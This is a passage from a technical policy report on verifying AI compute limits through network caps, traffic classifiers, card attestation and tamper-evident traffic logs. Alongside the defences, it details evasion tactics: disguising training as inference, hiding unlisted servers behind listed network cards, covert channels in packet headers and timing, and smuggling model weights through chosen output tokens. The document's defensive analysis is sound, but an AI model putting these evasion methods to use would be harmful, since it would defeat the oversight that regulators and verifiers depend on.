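Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) has the best-controlled comparison with ordinary training at a moderately large scale. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with ordinary training, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges a different one at each step. This spreads the traffic out, so a verifier looking for large bursts might miss it.

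Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that a cap of 1 Gb/s per card is too high. Each participant had at least eight GPUs sharing an internet connection. Lidin and colleagues assume an upload speed of 110 Mb/s, or about 14 Mb/s per GPU, which is about one-seventieth of the cap. Participants trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, which took 70 seconds on average. They sent only the largest values in each pseudo-gradient, heavily rounded, which made each update more than 146 times smaller.

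With that compression, an update should be about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s, about twice the 70 seconds. Some participants may have had faster links, or part of the upload may have happened outside the 70 seconds. Even if the exchange took twice as long, the GPUs would still have spent most of their time training.

The quality comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models also differed in their training text and methods. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that most earlier studies of DiLoCo hadn't tested models on practical tasks after fine-tuning. Once fine-tuned, Covenant-72B scored higher than K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on an ordinary cluster, on a set of harder mathematics problems (26.3% to 19.1%) but lower on school-level word problems (63.9% to 79.0%).

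Covenant-72B also used far less computation than the largest training runs. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 5 × 10²³ operations for its 1.1 trillion tokens. The US government's Executive Order 14110, in force until January 2025, set its reporting threshold about 200 times higher, at 10²⁶. Nobody has publicly shown that 500 steps between exchanges works for a model of Llama's size. But the owner in the example doesn't need 500, because with an exchange every 30 steps, the delay averages 3.4 seconds per step even without compression, and much of that can overlap with computing.

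### Lower caps, smaller pods and longer counts

The verifier can respond by lowering the cap. At 10 Mb/s per card, exchanging updates every 500 steps adds about 20 seconds per step instead of 0.2. But if the owner can compress the updates a hundredfold, the added time falls back to 0.2 seconds. The verifier can keep lowering the cap only until it interferes with inference.

A limit that leaves enough bandwidth for text traffic can still be far too low for training. At Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mb/s per pod, a 2-gigabyte Covenant update, produced after 20 minutes of training, would take over four hours to upload. Downloading updates from 19 other participants would take another three and a half days. The limit therefore still works against the largest public example of low-communication training, but the margin may shrink. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum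 Optimization* (2025) reports cutting traffic by up to 3,000 times compared with ordinary data-parallel training.

Smaller pods help if a copy of the model being trained no longer fits in one. Training needs more memory than inference because the GPUs also store gradients and the optimiser's running averages. At a typical 16 bytes per parameter, training Llama takes about 6.5 terabytes, more than five times the memory of a pod with 16 of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Meta used. The same pod could hold the 810 gigabytes needed for inference.

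The owner could get around this with *pipeline parallelism*, which puts successive layers of the model in different pods. For each token, a pod passes 16,384 intermediate values to the next pod and later sends the same number of gradient values back to the previous one. At Llama's training speed of about 21,000 tokens per second for each copy of the model, each pod would send about 11 Gb/s. This would fit under a cap of 1 Gb/s per card, which allows a 16-GPU pod 16 Gb/s. The verifier would have to lower the cap as well as shrink the pods.

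Developers have already done this kind of training on a smaller scale. In *Agora* (2026), 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs, used pipeline parallelism to train a model over the internet for 40 days. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) points out that pipeline training needs less communication relative to computation as models get larger. But Scher and Thiergart calculate that under a 1 Mb/s cap, even a model designed for this would process only 12.5 tokens per second. With hundredfold compression, its training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

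A verifier who only counts traffic can also add it up over days or weeks. At one 2-gigabyte update every 21 minutes, a Covenant participant would upload about 134 gigabytes a day. Eight GPUs writing text would send out only about 90 megabytes of tokens a day at the speeds in Scher and Thiergart's report. Newer GPUs are faster, but even a tenfold increase would bring the total to only about 900 megabytes. The owner would need another explanation for the outgoing data, such as video or backups.

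High traffic alone doesn't prove that servers are training. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes ByteDance's recommendation systems, in which servers fetch model parameters over the network even during inference. Servers that are training also send updates back, so a meter should record the direction of traffic as well as the amount.

### Why bytes do not equal computation

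Rules on AI training usually limit computation, so a verifier would like to convert bytes of traffic into operations. In ordinary data-parallel training, a copy of the model with *P* parameters that processes *T* tokens between exchanges does about 6*PT* operations and sends about 4*P* bytes, two for each parameter in each half of the all-reduce. The ratio is about 1.5*T* operations per byte, whatever the size of the model.

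The verifier therefore needs to know *T*, which the developer chooses. In Llama's training, each copy of the model processed about 131,000 tokens per step, which gives roughly 200,000 operations per byte. Covenant-72B's participants processed about 12 million tokens between exchanges and then compressed the result, which gives about 2.6 billion operations per byte uploaded. A run of 10²⁶ operations would send about 500 exabytes at Llama's ratio and 39 petabytes at Covenant's, 13,000 times less.

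Other choices also affect the ratio:

- **Parallelism layout.** In *fully sharded* training, each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest when needed, which raises data-parallel traffic by about half. Pipeline traffic depends on the number of tokens and the width of the model, not on its total number of parameters.
- **Mixture of experts.** These models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that uses a tenth of them does roughly a tenth of the computation of an ordinary model of the same size, but its gradients can be just as large. If the experts are in different servers, the GPUs also send tokens between servers, during both training and inference.
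- **Padding.** The owner can send meaningless data to make inference look like training or to hide the rhythm of an exchange. But padding only raises the count, so it can't hide a large transfer from a verifier who looks at the total.

A byte count is most useful when it is very low. If a pod has sent only a few gigabytes in a month, and the meter covers every link, the pod has hardly taken part in any known kind of large distributed training. A high count is harder to interpret without knowing what software is running.

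### Recognising training from its pattern

A verifier can also look at which machines communicate with each other, and when. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could probably use data they already collect to tell large-scale training from inference, but they listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem.

Jiang and colleagues' LLMPrism is the closest thing to a classifier based on network traffic. It runs on a large commercial training platform and uses switch records of each transfer's source, destination, size, start time and duration. It first groups GPUs that exchange data, then uses the cluster's layout to merge groups in the same servers into jobs. Gaps between transfers mark the training steps. Transfers between pipeline stages tend to be the same size, while exchanges between copies of the model vary, so the system can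 tell them apart.

On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, LLMPrism correctly identified 19 separate jobs from one minute of traffic records. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, it distinguished pipeline traffic from data-parallel traffic with 100% accuracy. A DPU or SmartNIC could collect the same kinds of records as a switch.

But every job in these tests was training, so the 100% doesn't measure how accurately training can be told from inference. Nobody tried to disguise the traffic. LLMPrism also relies on regular steps that each end with an exchange between copies of the model, a pattern that DiLoCo breaks.

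The best evidence on disguise comes from measurements of the GPU instead of the network. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine of the GPU's built-in readings, including power, memory use and traffic over PCI Express. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then tried 20 kinds of disguise, testing each on a classifier that hadn't seen it. Accuracy averaged 92.2%, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. Without the disguises they had designed by studying the classifier, the average was 95.2%. They assume the owner can't falsify the readings.

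Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by clamping a probe around a GPU's power cables. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, testing their detector on each after training it on others. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training in three cases. In the fourth, which mixed inference with small updates to a few added parameters, it caught 48% to 88%. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%. These results come from a single GPU and don't show how well a network meter would do.

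Other workloads can also look like training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulated five non-training workloads with a rhythm similar to training's, including inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. All three of its detection rules classified each of these workloads as training at least 97% of the time. Two of the rules detected asynchronous training, in which copies of the model aren't kept in sync, only about half the time. A network detector that relied on rhythm would probably have similar problems.

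### When a mistake stops a training run

These errors are easier to tolerate in metering than in gating. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training runs. At that rate, checking each of 128 pods doing permitted work once would raise about four false alarms. A verifier who was only metering could ask the owner for an explanation or watch those pods for another week, whereas an automatic gate would cut off their traffic.

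The threshold for an alarm depends on who sets it. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to avoid missing a run, while a cloud company would want fewer so that it doesn't flag legitimate customers.

A fixed cap avoids this problem because it applies to every workload and doesn't require a classifier. But it restricts every workload all the time, and how much it will slow each one is hard to predict. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) modelled training and inference on up to 4,096 GPUs. They found that reducing network performance had little effect up to a point and then caused a sharp slowdown. That point varied greatly between workloads, so a cap that barely affects one service could make another unusable.

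Wrongly stopping a permitted training run can be expensive. In ordinary training, every copy of the model waits for the others, so cutting off one 128-GPU pod would idle all 16,384 GPUs in a run like Llama's. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the idle time would cost about $49,000 an hour, or $1.2 million a day. The developer could also lose any work done since the model was last saved.

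A gate that sometimes cut off the wrong pod would do the most damage to developers who comply with the cap and train in the ordinary way. An owner evading the cap might lose much less by using Decoupled DiLoCo, which lets the remaining groups of chips continue when one group drops out. In Google's simulations of frequent hardware failures, the cluster still did 88% of its normal useful work with Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

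## Proving which machines belong to a cluster

A low byte count is reassuring only if the verifier knows about every card in the cluster. Some of the parts for building a reliable list of cards already exist. Nvidia's cards can sign a statement of which firmware they are running, and several standards define how to encrypt the links between cards. Schemes to combine the two are still proposals.

### One attestation exchange

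Nvidia's cards attest through SPDM, a standard from an industry association called DMTF. On a BlueField-3, according to Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, a remote verifier can go through the card's BMC:

1. The verifier generates a 32-byte random number, called a *nonce*, and sends it with a request for measurements.
2. The card's security controller signs the measurements together with the nonce.
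3. The verifier downloads the result and the card's certificate chain. It checks the signature, then follows the certificates up to one it already trusts, which is Nvidia's.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

Without the nonce, the owner could save a good report on Monday, install different firmware on Tuesday and keep submitting Monday's report. The messages will usually travel over the owner's network, so the owner can block them, but it can't alter a report without invalidating the signature.

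Nvidia puts one certificate in write-protected memory when it makes the card. The card creates two more each time it starts, according to Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates*. These two contain hashes of the firmware, and the card signs the measurements with the private key for the last one.

Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists the 11 items in the report:

| What the card reports | Number of items | Does Nvidia publish a reference value? |
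|---|---|---|
| Version of the report format | 1 | Yes |
| Hashes of the firmware for the security controller, network chip and Arm cores | 3 | Yes |
| Hashes of the rollback counters, which block old firmware | 2 | No |
| Hashes of security settings | 4 | No |
| Card's manufacturer and model | 1 | Yes |

For the six items without a reference value, a verifier could record the hashes during an inspection and check later whether they had changed. It is unclear which settings the four security hashes cover, so turning off zero-trust mode might not change any of them.

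The list has no entry for the Linux system on the Arm cores or the applications that run on it, so a meter installed there could disappear without affecting the report. The list also omits the network policy, the host, the GPUs and the cables. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) has a category for configurable firmware policy, but mostly lets vendors decide what their devices measure. The only BlueField-3 item in that category is the version of the report format.

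A fresh signature can also cover old measurements. Some devices can't take new measurements on request, and DMTF says that a verifier must restart such a device to get new ones. Nvidia's *SPDM DSP0274*, which lists the SPDM features its cards support, doesn't mention measuring on request. A verifier should therefore probably assume that the values date from the last restart and wouldn't reveal an attack on firmware already running in memory.

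Nvidia says its attestation scheme also covers the network cards that carry gradients (ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9) and the switch chip for sixth-generation NVLink.

### From one card to a list of members

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 servers, each with eight GPUs and eight network cards. A membership scheme for its 8,000 cards could work like this:

1. **Enrolment.** Inspectors visit the building and match each card's factory certificate to a server and a switch port. The verifier signs the list and gives it a serial number and an expiry date, so the owner can't go back to an old one.
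2. **Key release.** A key server sends each card a nonce and checks its answer. If the card is on the list and its measurements match, the server sends it a key for encrypting traffic to other members. Cards reject traffic that isn't encrypted with a current key.
3. **Renewal.** The keys expire after an hour, and each card has to attest again to get the next one.
4. **Removal.** The verifier takes a card off the list, and the key server stops renewing its keys.

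Without steps 2 to 4, the list only records which servers belong to the cluster. An unlisted server could still exchange gradients with the listed ones, because nothing would make the listed servers' cards block its traffic.

The key server has to encrypt each key so that only the card that attested can read it. SPDM includes a key exchange that can do this by opening an encrypted session with the device that signed the report. But the commands Nvidia lists for its cards cover only certificates, challenges and measurements, so Nvidia would probably have to add the exchange to its firmware. The card would also have to keep the key where the owner's administrators can't read it. If software on the Arm cores handled the key, an administrator could copy it to an unlisted card.

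With hourly renewal, the server would have to renew keys for just over two cards per second, which isn't much work. An outage is the greater danger, because training would stop when the keys expired. Giving each card its next key an hour early would leave engineers some time to fix the server. The verifier, or several parties jointly, would have to control the server, since an owner who controlled it could send keys to any card.

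Cards break, so the list has to change often. If 2% of the 8,000 cards failed each year, the owner would replace about three a week. Inspectors could enrol spare cards in advance and store them under seal, so they would not need to visit for every replacement. O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace broken hardware securely as an open research question.

### What link encryption authenticates

Four kinds of link encryption could enforce the list. The MACsec standard encrypts Ethernet links, and IPsec encrypts internet packets. Google designed PSP for traffic between its own servers and published it in 2022. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that adapts Ethernet for AI clusters, included a security layer in its 2025 specification.

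| | Who shares a key | What a valid packet shows |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Devices on the same link, such as a card and its switch | It came from a device on that link with the key |
| IPsec | Two endpoints, which can identify themselves with certificates | It came from the endpoint at the other end |
| PSP | The two ends of one connection | It belongs to that connection; other software must check who is at each end |
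| Ultra Ethernet security layer | A group of endpoints | It came from a member of the group |

MACsec is the weakest fit because each switch decrypts every packet and encrypts it again for the next link. The verifier would have to put every switch on the list, and a receiving card would rely on the switches to check the original sender.

The Ultra Ethernet layer is the closest match, because its group could serve as the list of cluster members. But a removed card would still know the group's key, so the key server would have to send a new key to all the remaining cards. With IPsec or PSP, only the cards that had been communicating with the removed card would need to drop its keys. All four are for Ethernet or internet packets, so an InfiniBand cluster would need something else.

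None of them identifies the GPU that produced the data. A packet with a valid key passed through a listed card, or at least through something that had the card's key.

### RAND's fixed set, and a version built on cards

The best-known proposal for limiting cluster membership, the fixed set, enforces the limit on the AI chips. A fixed set is a pod of chips authorised in advance to connect only to one another. O'Gara and colleagues trace the idea to a 2024 paper by Kulp and colleagues for RAND, a US research organization. The chips would use a root of trust to check for altered firmware or additional chips, and would stop working if they detected either.

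A card-based version would move the boundary from the chip to the edge of the server. This has some advantages:

- An owner might be able to add it to an existing cluster, if the card vendor supplied the firmware.
- The verifier could replace a broken card by updating a list, while a set fixed at the factory makes repairs harder.
- It could cover a route that the chip-based version might miss. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner could avoid limits on direct connections between chips by sending data over PCI Express to the CPU and from there to other chips. If that data left the server through a listed card, the card could block it.

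The main disadvantage of the card-based version is that it identifies the network card rather than the GPUs. An owner could replace the GPUs behind a listed card, or add more, without changing anything the card reports. The owner might also get around the limit just by adding another network card, whereas a chip that blocks communication with unlisted chips would do so over any cable.

Later proposals, such as the adjustable cap, are more flexible, and most rely on encryption. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves an AI chip and limiting who gets the decryption keys. They note that Nvidia's H100 GPU already has encryption hardware for PCI Express, but that its NVLink ports would probably need their own. In encrypted cluster formation, described in the companion to Petrie and colleagues' report, an outside system also approves each chip's list of partners.

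There is little engineering evidence for any of these. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals "remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective".

Buyers would also need a reason to accept such limits. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests letting buyers in less trusted countries import more chips if the chips have a new "High Security" certification from the US government.

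### Fifty servers behind the list

Suppose the owner of the 1,000-server cluster secretly adds 50 servers. The owner puts an ordinary network card in each of 50 listed servers and connects each card by cable to a different unlisted server. In this example, every server can hold a full copy of the model.

At each training step, an unlisted server sends its gradient to the listed server in front of it. The listed server adds it to its own, takes part in the all-reduce as usual, and passes the total back. The unlisted server needs no key because the listed server's card decrypts incoming data before writing it to that server's memory.

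The key server's records would correctly show 8,000 listed cards, 8,000 valid signatures and no unexpected firmware, but the job would be using 8,400 GPUs instead of 8,000. The meters wouldn't detect the extra GPUs either, because the sum of two gradients takes up exactly as much space as one, so each listed card would send the same number of bytes as before.

A gain of 5% may not be worth the risk of getting caught. But the owner could put an unlisted server behind every listed one, which would double the size of the cluster without changing the records.

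**Opening the servers.** An inspector who opened 60 servers at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50 extra cards. The owner could respond by connecting all 50 unlisted servers to one another and linking them to the cluster through a single listed server, which the inspector would have only a 6% chance of opening. The unlisted servers would sum their gradients first, so only one total would have to cross that link. Tracing every cable would work better than sampling but would take much longer.

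Baker and colleagues propose comparing a data centre's measured power use with the amount its declared work should need. If each server uses 10 kilowatts, the 50 unlisted servers add 500 kilowatts to the cluster's 10 megawatts. To notice them, the verifier would have to predict the total to within 5% and meter every power supply. An owner could avoid the meters by putting the extra servers in the building next door.

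A server's CPU can list the network cards plugged into it, so a signed inventory would reveal an extra card. This works only if the verifier can trust the host's operating system, and the DPU was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

The staff who install 50 servers and their cables know the machines exist. Baker and colleagues recommend staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology. They caution that the results depend on how many people are involved in the scheme and how loyal they are.

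A card's attestation covers only the card. To show that particular GPUs sit behind it, the verifier needs a separate report from each GPU, with its own nonce and certificates, as a user of Nvidia's developer forum describes in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. Even then, the card could be in one building and the GPU in another, so the two would have to authenticate each other over the server's internal connection. This would still not rule out a second link, because a signature can't prove that a connection is the only one. To rule that out, the verifier has to inspect the wiring or seal it. The design by Petrie and colleagues seals it with a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and a processor that handles everything going in or out.

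## Logs that an outside verifier can check without seeing the data

An AI company may be willing to show that its cluster follows a rule, but not to hand over its model, its training data or its customers' prompts. A device can instead record fingerprints of the traffic, which reveal very little by themselves but prevent the company from later changing its account of what it sent. A DPU could do this, though most published designs put separate devices on the cables.

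Engineers have built prototypes of several parts, including traffic hashing, a network card that authenticates every message, and private proofs about traffic logs. The complete schemes still exist only as protocol designs and cost estimates.

### Fingerprints now, data later

With a good hash function, the same data always gives the same hash, or *digest*, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives it too. A company that hands over a digest has therefore committed itself to the data without revealing it. Cankaya and colleagues apply this to traffic between a data centre and the outside world:

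1. A device on the cable hashes each group of packets and sends the digest to the verifier. Both sides record the time.
2. The operator keeps the contents of the packets, along with the prompts that produced them.
3. Later, the verifier picks some digests at random and challenges the operator to explain them.
4. The operator loads the matching data into a small cluster, in a facility that both sides accept. The cluster reruns the model, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. The verifier learns whether the digests match but doesn't see the data.

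Suppose the device hashes 150 packets at a time, and each packet carries one token of a chatbot's answer. One answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70. The first digest covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the operator has to record that split to rebuild the same 150 packets. Larger groups produce fewer digests, but each challenge takes more work to answer. With one digest a month, the operator would have to rerun the whole month to answer a challenge.

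Cankaya and colleagues estimate that for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, with one token and one digest per packet, the verifier would store 200 petabytes of digests a year and the operator 1,260 petabytes of data. The operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. Hashing 100 packets together would cut the digests to 2 petabytes a year.

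The hash function has to withstand deliberate cheating, which ordinary network checksums don't. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, an engineering firm's notes on its prototype, gives an example in which an attacker adjusts only a few bytes of padding to give two payment messages, one for 1,000 and one for 9,000, the same checksum. Digests also have to be long enough that different packets are unlikely to share one by chance. On a 400-gigabit link full of the smallest packets, two different packets would probably share a 64-bit digest within about nine seconds, while a match between 128-bit digests would take over a thousand years.

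A curious verifier could try to guess the data. If a packet contains a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier can hash all 200,000 possible packets and find the one that matches the log. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a month of guessing with one very fast hashing chip could recover passages of up to about seven tokens. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing 100 packets together.

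### How many challenges are enough

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a bigger cluster doesn't need more challenges if the same share of its records is false.

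But the same share of a bigger cluster's traffic can hide more data. The 100,000-GPU cluster would send about 6.3 quadrillion packets a year. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model at 200 bytes per packet would take 5 billion packets, less than 0.0001% of the total. If the verifier spread 3,200 challenges over the year, it would have a 0.25% chance of picking one of those packets. It would need about 4 million challenges to raise that chance to 96%. Random challenges are therefore good at catching routine misreporting but not a single model theft.

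### Tapping the links

Baker and colleagues make network taps one of their six layers of verification. Inside a server, a tap would have to copy terabytes per second from proprietary connections such as NVLink. At the network cards or switches, the rate drops to around 100 gigabytes per second and the equipment is easier to modify, but the verifier sees less of the work. Even at that rate, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to sample the traffic or process it immediately.

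In the protocol proposed by Baker and colleagues, the taps record random samples of everything going in and out of the AI chips, including *kernels*, the small programs that GPUs run. The verifier reruns some of the kernels on chips that both sides have secured, to check that the kernels do what the operator claims. It then has to establish that the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. The verifier could predict from the code what the traffic should contain, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic.

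They also suggest a cruder check, in which the tap sends the cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory, then requests it back. A cluster that returned the data correctly would have had little room for a hidden model at that moment.

Cankaya's tap study, updated in April 2026, estimates the upfront cost of the taps:

| Links | Share of data-centre cost | What the taps would record |
|---|---|---|
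| North-south | Under 0.01% | All traffic |
| Storage | 0.3–0.5% in the main text, 0.6–0.75% in an appendix | Digests of all traffic |
| Optical links between GPUs | About 0.2–1.5% | Random samples |
| Copper links between GPUs | No estimate | Little or nothing without the vendor's help |

North-south taps are cheap because text uses little bandwidth. A unit of 256 GPUs answering users at full speed would send out about 0.77 gigabits per second. Even with 100 times that traffic, the parts for a 200,000-GPU site would cost about $885,000, compared with $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of that size. The estimates leave out the physical security needed to stop the operator from running another cable around the tap, and that security could easily cost more than the parts.

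Traffic between GPUs is too heavy to record in full, since the same 256-GPU unit could exchange about 205 terabits per second with other units. The study proposes a splitter on every fibre and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recording device. A 0.01% sample of the traffic would be about 20 gigabits per second.

A small sample can be useful because a piece of a gradient is effectively unique. The operator would label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, and the verifier could rerun part of that step to check whether the numbers matched. If a hidden job produced 1% of the traffic, 320 random samples would have a 96% chance of including some of it, though the verifier would still have to recognise it.

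A splitter that diverts 5% or 10% of the light leaves less for the receiving equipment, and many links have little light to spare. According to the study, a 10% split would probably cause a measurable rise in failures across a large cluster. Splitters are impractical on many of the cheaper short-range fibres, so the operator might have to replace the equipment at both ends of those links.

Nobody can passively split the signal in a copper cable. A device would have to read the signal and send it again, which adds delay, or the switch vendor would have to add a way to copy it. According to the study, either approach would probably need at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Copper cables connect the GPUs inside many scale-up domains, so a secret job small enough to fit in one could avoid the optical taps between GPUs. The verifier would then have to catch the job's instructions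 or results at the edge of the data centre.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device is meant to do this. It would sit on the north-south links, ideally at a point where the traffic is no longer encrypted. Hashing packet contents wouldn't be enough, because people can also hide messages in how they send packets. For example, a sender can often choose a connection's port number. Choosing 5000 for a zero and 5001 for a one sends one secret bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second.

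The device would close this channel by rewriting the packet headers. It could set unused fields to zero, but some fields have to be unpredictable, or an attacker could hijack the connection. Whoever picked the random values could hide a message in them, so the operator and the verifier would generate them together. Each side first commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. Neither side can control the result, because neither can change its number after seeing the other's. The device would also keep a table of the changes so that replies reach the right connection.

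An operator could also send a message by varying the gaps between packets. To prevent this, the device would hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule. It could also fix the order of the connections and the number of packets from each, since packet order can carry a lot of information.

The operator also has reason to distrust the device, because the verifier might have programmed it to leak company secrets. The design therefore uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two outputs without a processor. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier. The operator can recompute every digest from its own data and confirm that nothing else went out. The operator's equipment also re-times the digests, in case the hash processor is signalling through their timing. Another splitter after that equipment lets the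 verifier check that the operator hasn't altered the digests.

This arrangement limits the choice of hash function. Amodo Design considers keyed hashes, which only someone with a secret key can compute. An operator without the key would find it hard to forge a record, but also couldn't recompute the digests to check that they contained no stolen data, and would have to trust the verifier on that.

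Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in Python but haven't built it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,500 the speed of a single 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have built header-rewriting devices that reach 100 gigabits per second, but for networks where one party trusts the device. The German stock exchange uses dozens of taps built on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The parts are therefore fairly well proven, but their combination is untested. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

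### The leak through model outputs

The largest remaining leak is in the chatbot's answers. Several possible next tokens are often almost equally likely, and tiny rounding differences can change which one the model outputs when someone reruns it. A verifier who tolerates these differences also gives the operator some freedom to choose tokens that encode a hidden message.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate this freedom at about 0.1 bits per token. In their worst case, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens per second, and the operator controls every answer. This would leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

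That is also enough for some low-communication training. A 2-gigabyte update like Covenant-72B's would take less than seven minutes to leak, and Covenant's participants trained for 20 minutes between exchanges. Even if only half the GPUs were answering users, the other half could send an update about every 13 minutes. Updates from outside could arrive disguised as prompts, because the design doesn't restrict hidden messages in incoming data.

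One remedy is to make the model's answers exactly reproducible. The operator would record the software versions, the random seeds and which requests the GPUs processed together. The verifier could then rerun the work on identical hardware, or on software that imitates it, and reject any answer that differs. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek has published software for reproducible inference that supposedly slows the model very little.

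Alternatively, the gateway could add a little noise to the model's token probabilities before choosing each token, enough to hide the rounding differences. The cluster would have to consult the gateway for every token, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would add less than 0.02% to the time per token. Even if either remedy worked fully, much slower leaks would remain, such as the choice of when to fake a hardware failure, which they estimate could leak about a kilobit a day.

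### Vendor keys or optics

A log from a DPU is only as trustworthy as the vendor's chip and the keys that sign its firmware and reports. Nobody can patch sabotaged silicon after installation, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single technique can adequately assure a buyer that a highly capable adversary hasn't sabotaged a chip.

Splitters rely on optics instead. Either side can examine one, measure how much light comes out, and connect its own processor to its own output, so the two sides don't have to agree on a chip they both trust. Petrie and colleagues propose putting a shared processor beside each AI chip, with an open design that everyone can audit. It could check much more than a splitter can, but every party would have to be satisfied with its supply chain.

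A splitter shows only the light in its own fibre. A DPU could also report how many bytes each connection carried, match connections to jobs, and label transfers for later checking, all without diverting any light.

The DPU could log a digest of every packet it sends, while the verifier uses splitters to capture packets at random and looks for each one's digest in the log. If the DPU left 0.1% of packets out of the log, checking 3,200 captured packets would reveal the omission 96% of the time, even if the vendor had helped the owner cheat. However, the DPU would have to hash every packet, and Amodo Design found that a BlueField-3 couldn't hash fast enough to keep up with a 400-gigabit link.

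*Verifiable Network-Performance Measurements* (2010) describes a similar check between neighbouring internet networks. Each network issues receipts for the traffic it receives and delivers, so a network that misreports its performance contradicts its neighbours' receipts. This works less well inside an AI cluster, where one owner controls all the devices and could make the receipts agree. A splitter under the verifier's control would provide an independent check on them.

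### A card that numbers every message

*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi et al., 2025) describes a working SmartNIC that makes it harder to falsify a record of messages. A small security module on its FPGA card sits between the RDMA hardware and the connection to the host's memory, so RDMA traffic has to go through it. On Intel's E2200, by contrast, RDMA traffic can bypass the programmable pipeline.

For each outgoing message, the module increases a counter and computes a code from the message, the counter, the card's ID and a secret key. The receiving card recomputes the code and checks that the counter has the next expected value. If software on the host repeats, drops or reorders messages, the counter no longer matches the expected value. The software also can't give two different messages the same number, so it can't send one version to a colleague's server and show another to the verifier.

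Giantsidi and colleagues used an automated prover to verify the security of the protocols. In their tests, the card had three to five times lower latency than network software running in secure enclaves on the main processor. Complete systems built on the card had up to six times the throughput of versions that used enclaves. The results are encouraging, but enclaves are slow, so the figures don't show how much slower the module would be than an ordinary card. The tests also used systems such as replicated data stores, which have very different traffic from AI training.

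The design assumes that an attacker may control the host and try to reprogram the card, but that the manufacturer, the supply chain and the card's physical package are trustworthy. A verifier can't take the second assumption for granted when the owner has the card. Whoever sets up the system also loads the secret keys, so an owner who did the setup could produce valid codes for messages that no card ever sent.

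### When the traffic is encrypted

Encryption can keep unlisted machines out of a cluster, but it makes the log harder to check. A tap outside the card hashes the encrypted packets, so the operator must keep the session keys as well as the data to reproduce those exact packets when challenged. An operator that chose the keys freely could hide a message in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating them jointly, as with the port numbers.

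This fails if the operator never has the keys. *Confidential computing* keeps them inside a chip to protect customers from whoever runs the server. Once the chip deletes a key, even an honest operator can't show what the packets contained. Nitro cards have the same problem if, as AWS says, its own staff can't read the cards' keys. A verifier could tap Amazon's cables and collect millions of packet digests, but Amazon would be unable to show what the packets contained.

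Cankaya's tap study suggests leaving the tapped links unencrypted, or adding an active device that decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic. It notes that some AI chips, including Google's and AMD's, don't encrypt their dedicated chip-to-chip links, but that Nvidia is moving towards encrypting more. A DPU could avoid the problem by hashing data before encrypting it, but a splitter would then see only the encrypted version and couldn't check the DPU's digests unless someone had kept the key.

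### What bare totals give away

A verifier who receives only byte counts can still work out the model's size. In the Llama example, the verifier could add up the bytes that the 128 cards serving one copy of the model send in a training step, halve the total to get the size of the gradient, and calculate the number of parameters from that. Timestamps would also reveal how long each step took, and counts for each connection could reveal how the developer had divided the model between servers.

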